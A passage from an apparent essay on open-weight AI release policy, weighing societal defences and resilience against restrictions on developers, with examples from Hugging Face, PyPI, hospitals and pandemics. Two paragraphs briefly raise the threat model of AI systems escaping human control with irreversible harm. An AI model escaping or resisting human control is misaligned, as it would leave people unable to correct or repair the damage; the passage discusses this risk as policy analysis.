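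Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have made a similar argument, according to the L.A. Times. They compared AI with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. The argument suits a company that wants to keep selling its models, but the defences at Hugging Face and PyPI did limit the harm from other companies' mistakes.

Resilience has a great advantage over the other checks because it works on releases by every developer, including those that no regulator can reach. According to the earlier formula with q, defences that stopped nine tenths of catastrophes would lower the total risk about as much as making every developer ten times as careful.

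Defences might be good enough against attacks on computers, where a company can restore its files and correct the weakness. But when a single release can do irreversible harm, defences have to work the first time. A new disease could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine. If a release led to AI systems that people could no longer control, there might be nobody left able to repair the damage.

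Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will suddenly escape human control, so they see less need to prepare for that in ways that reduce resilience. If they are wrong, their argument against restriction is much less convincing for the most capable systems, though it would still hold for less capable ones.

Defenders need time even for harms that people can repair. A hospital might take two years to replace its old software. If open-weight models continue to trail the best models by about four months, attackers could have several new generations of open-weight models before the hospital finishes.
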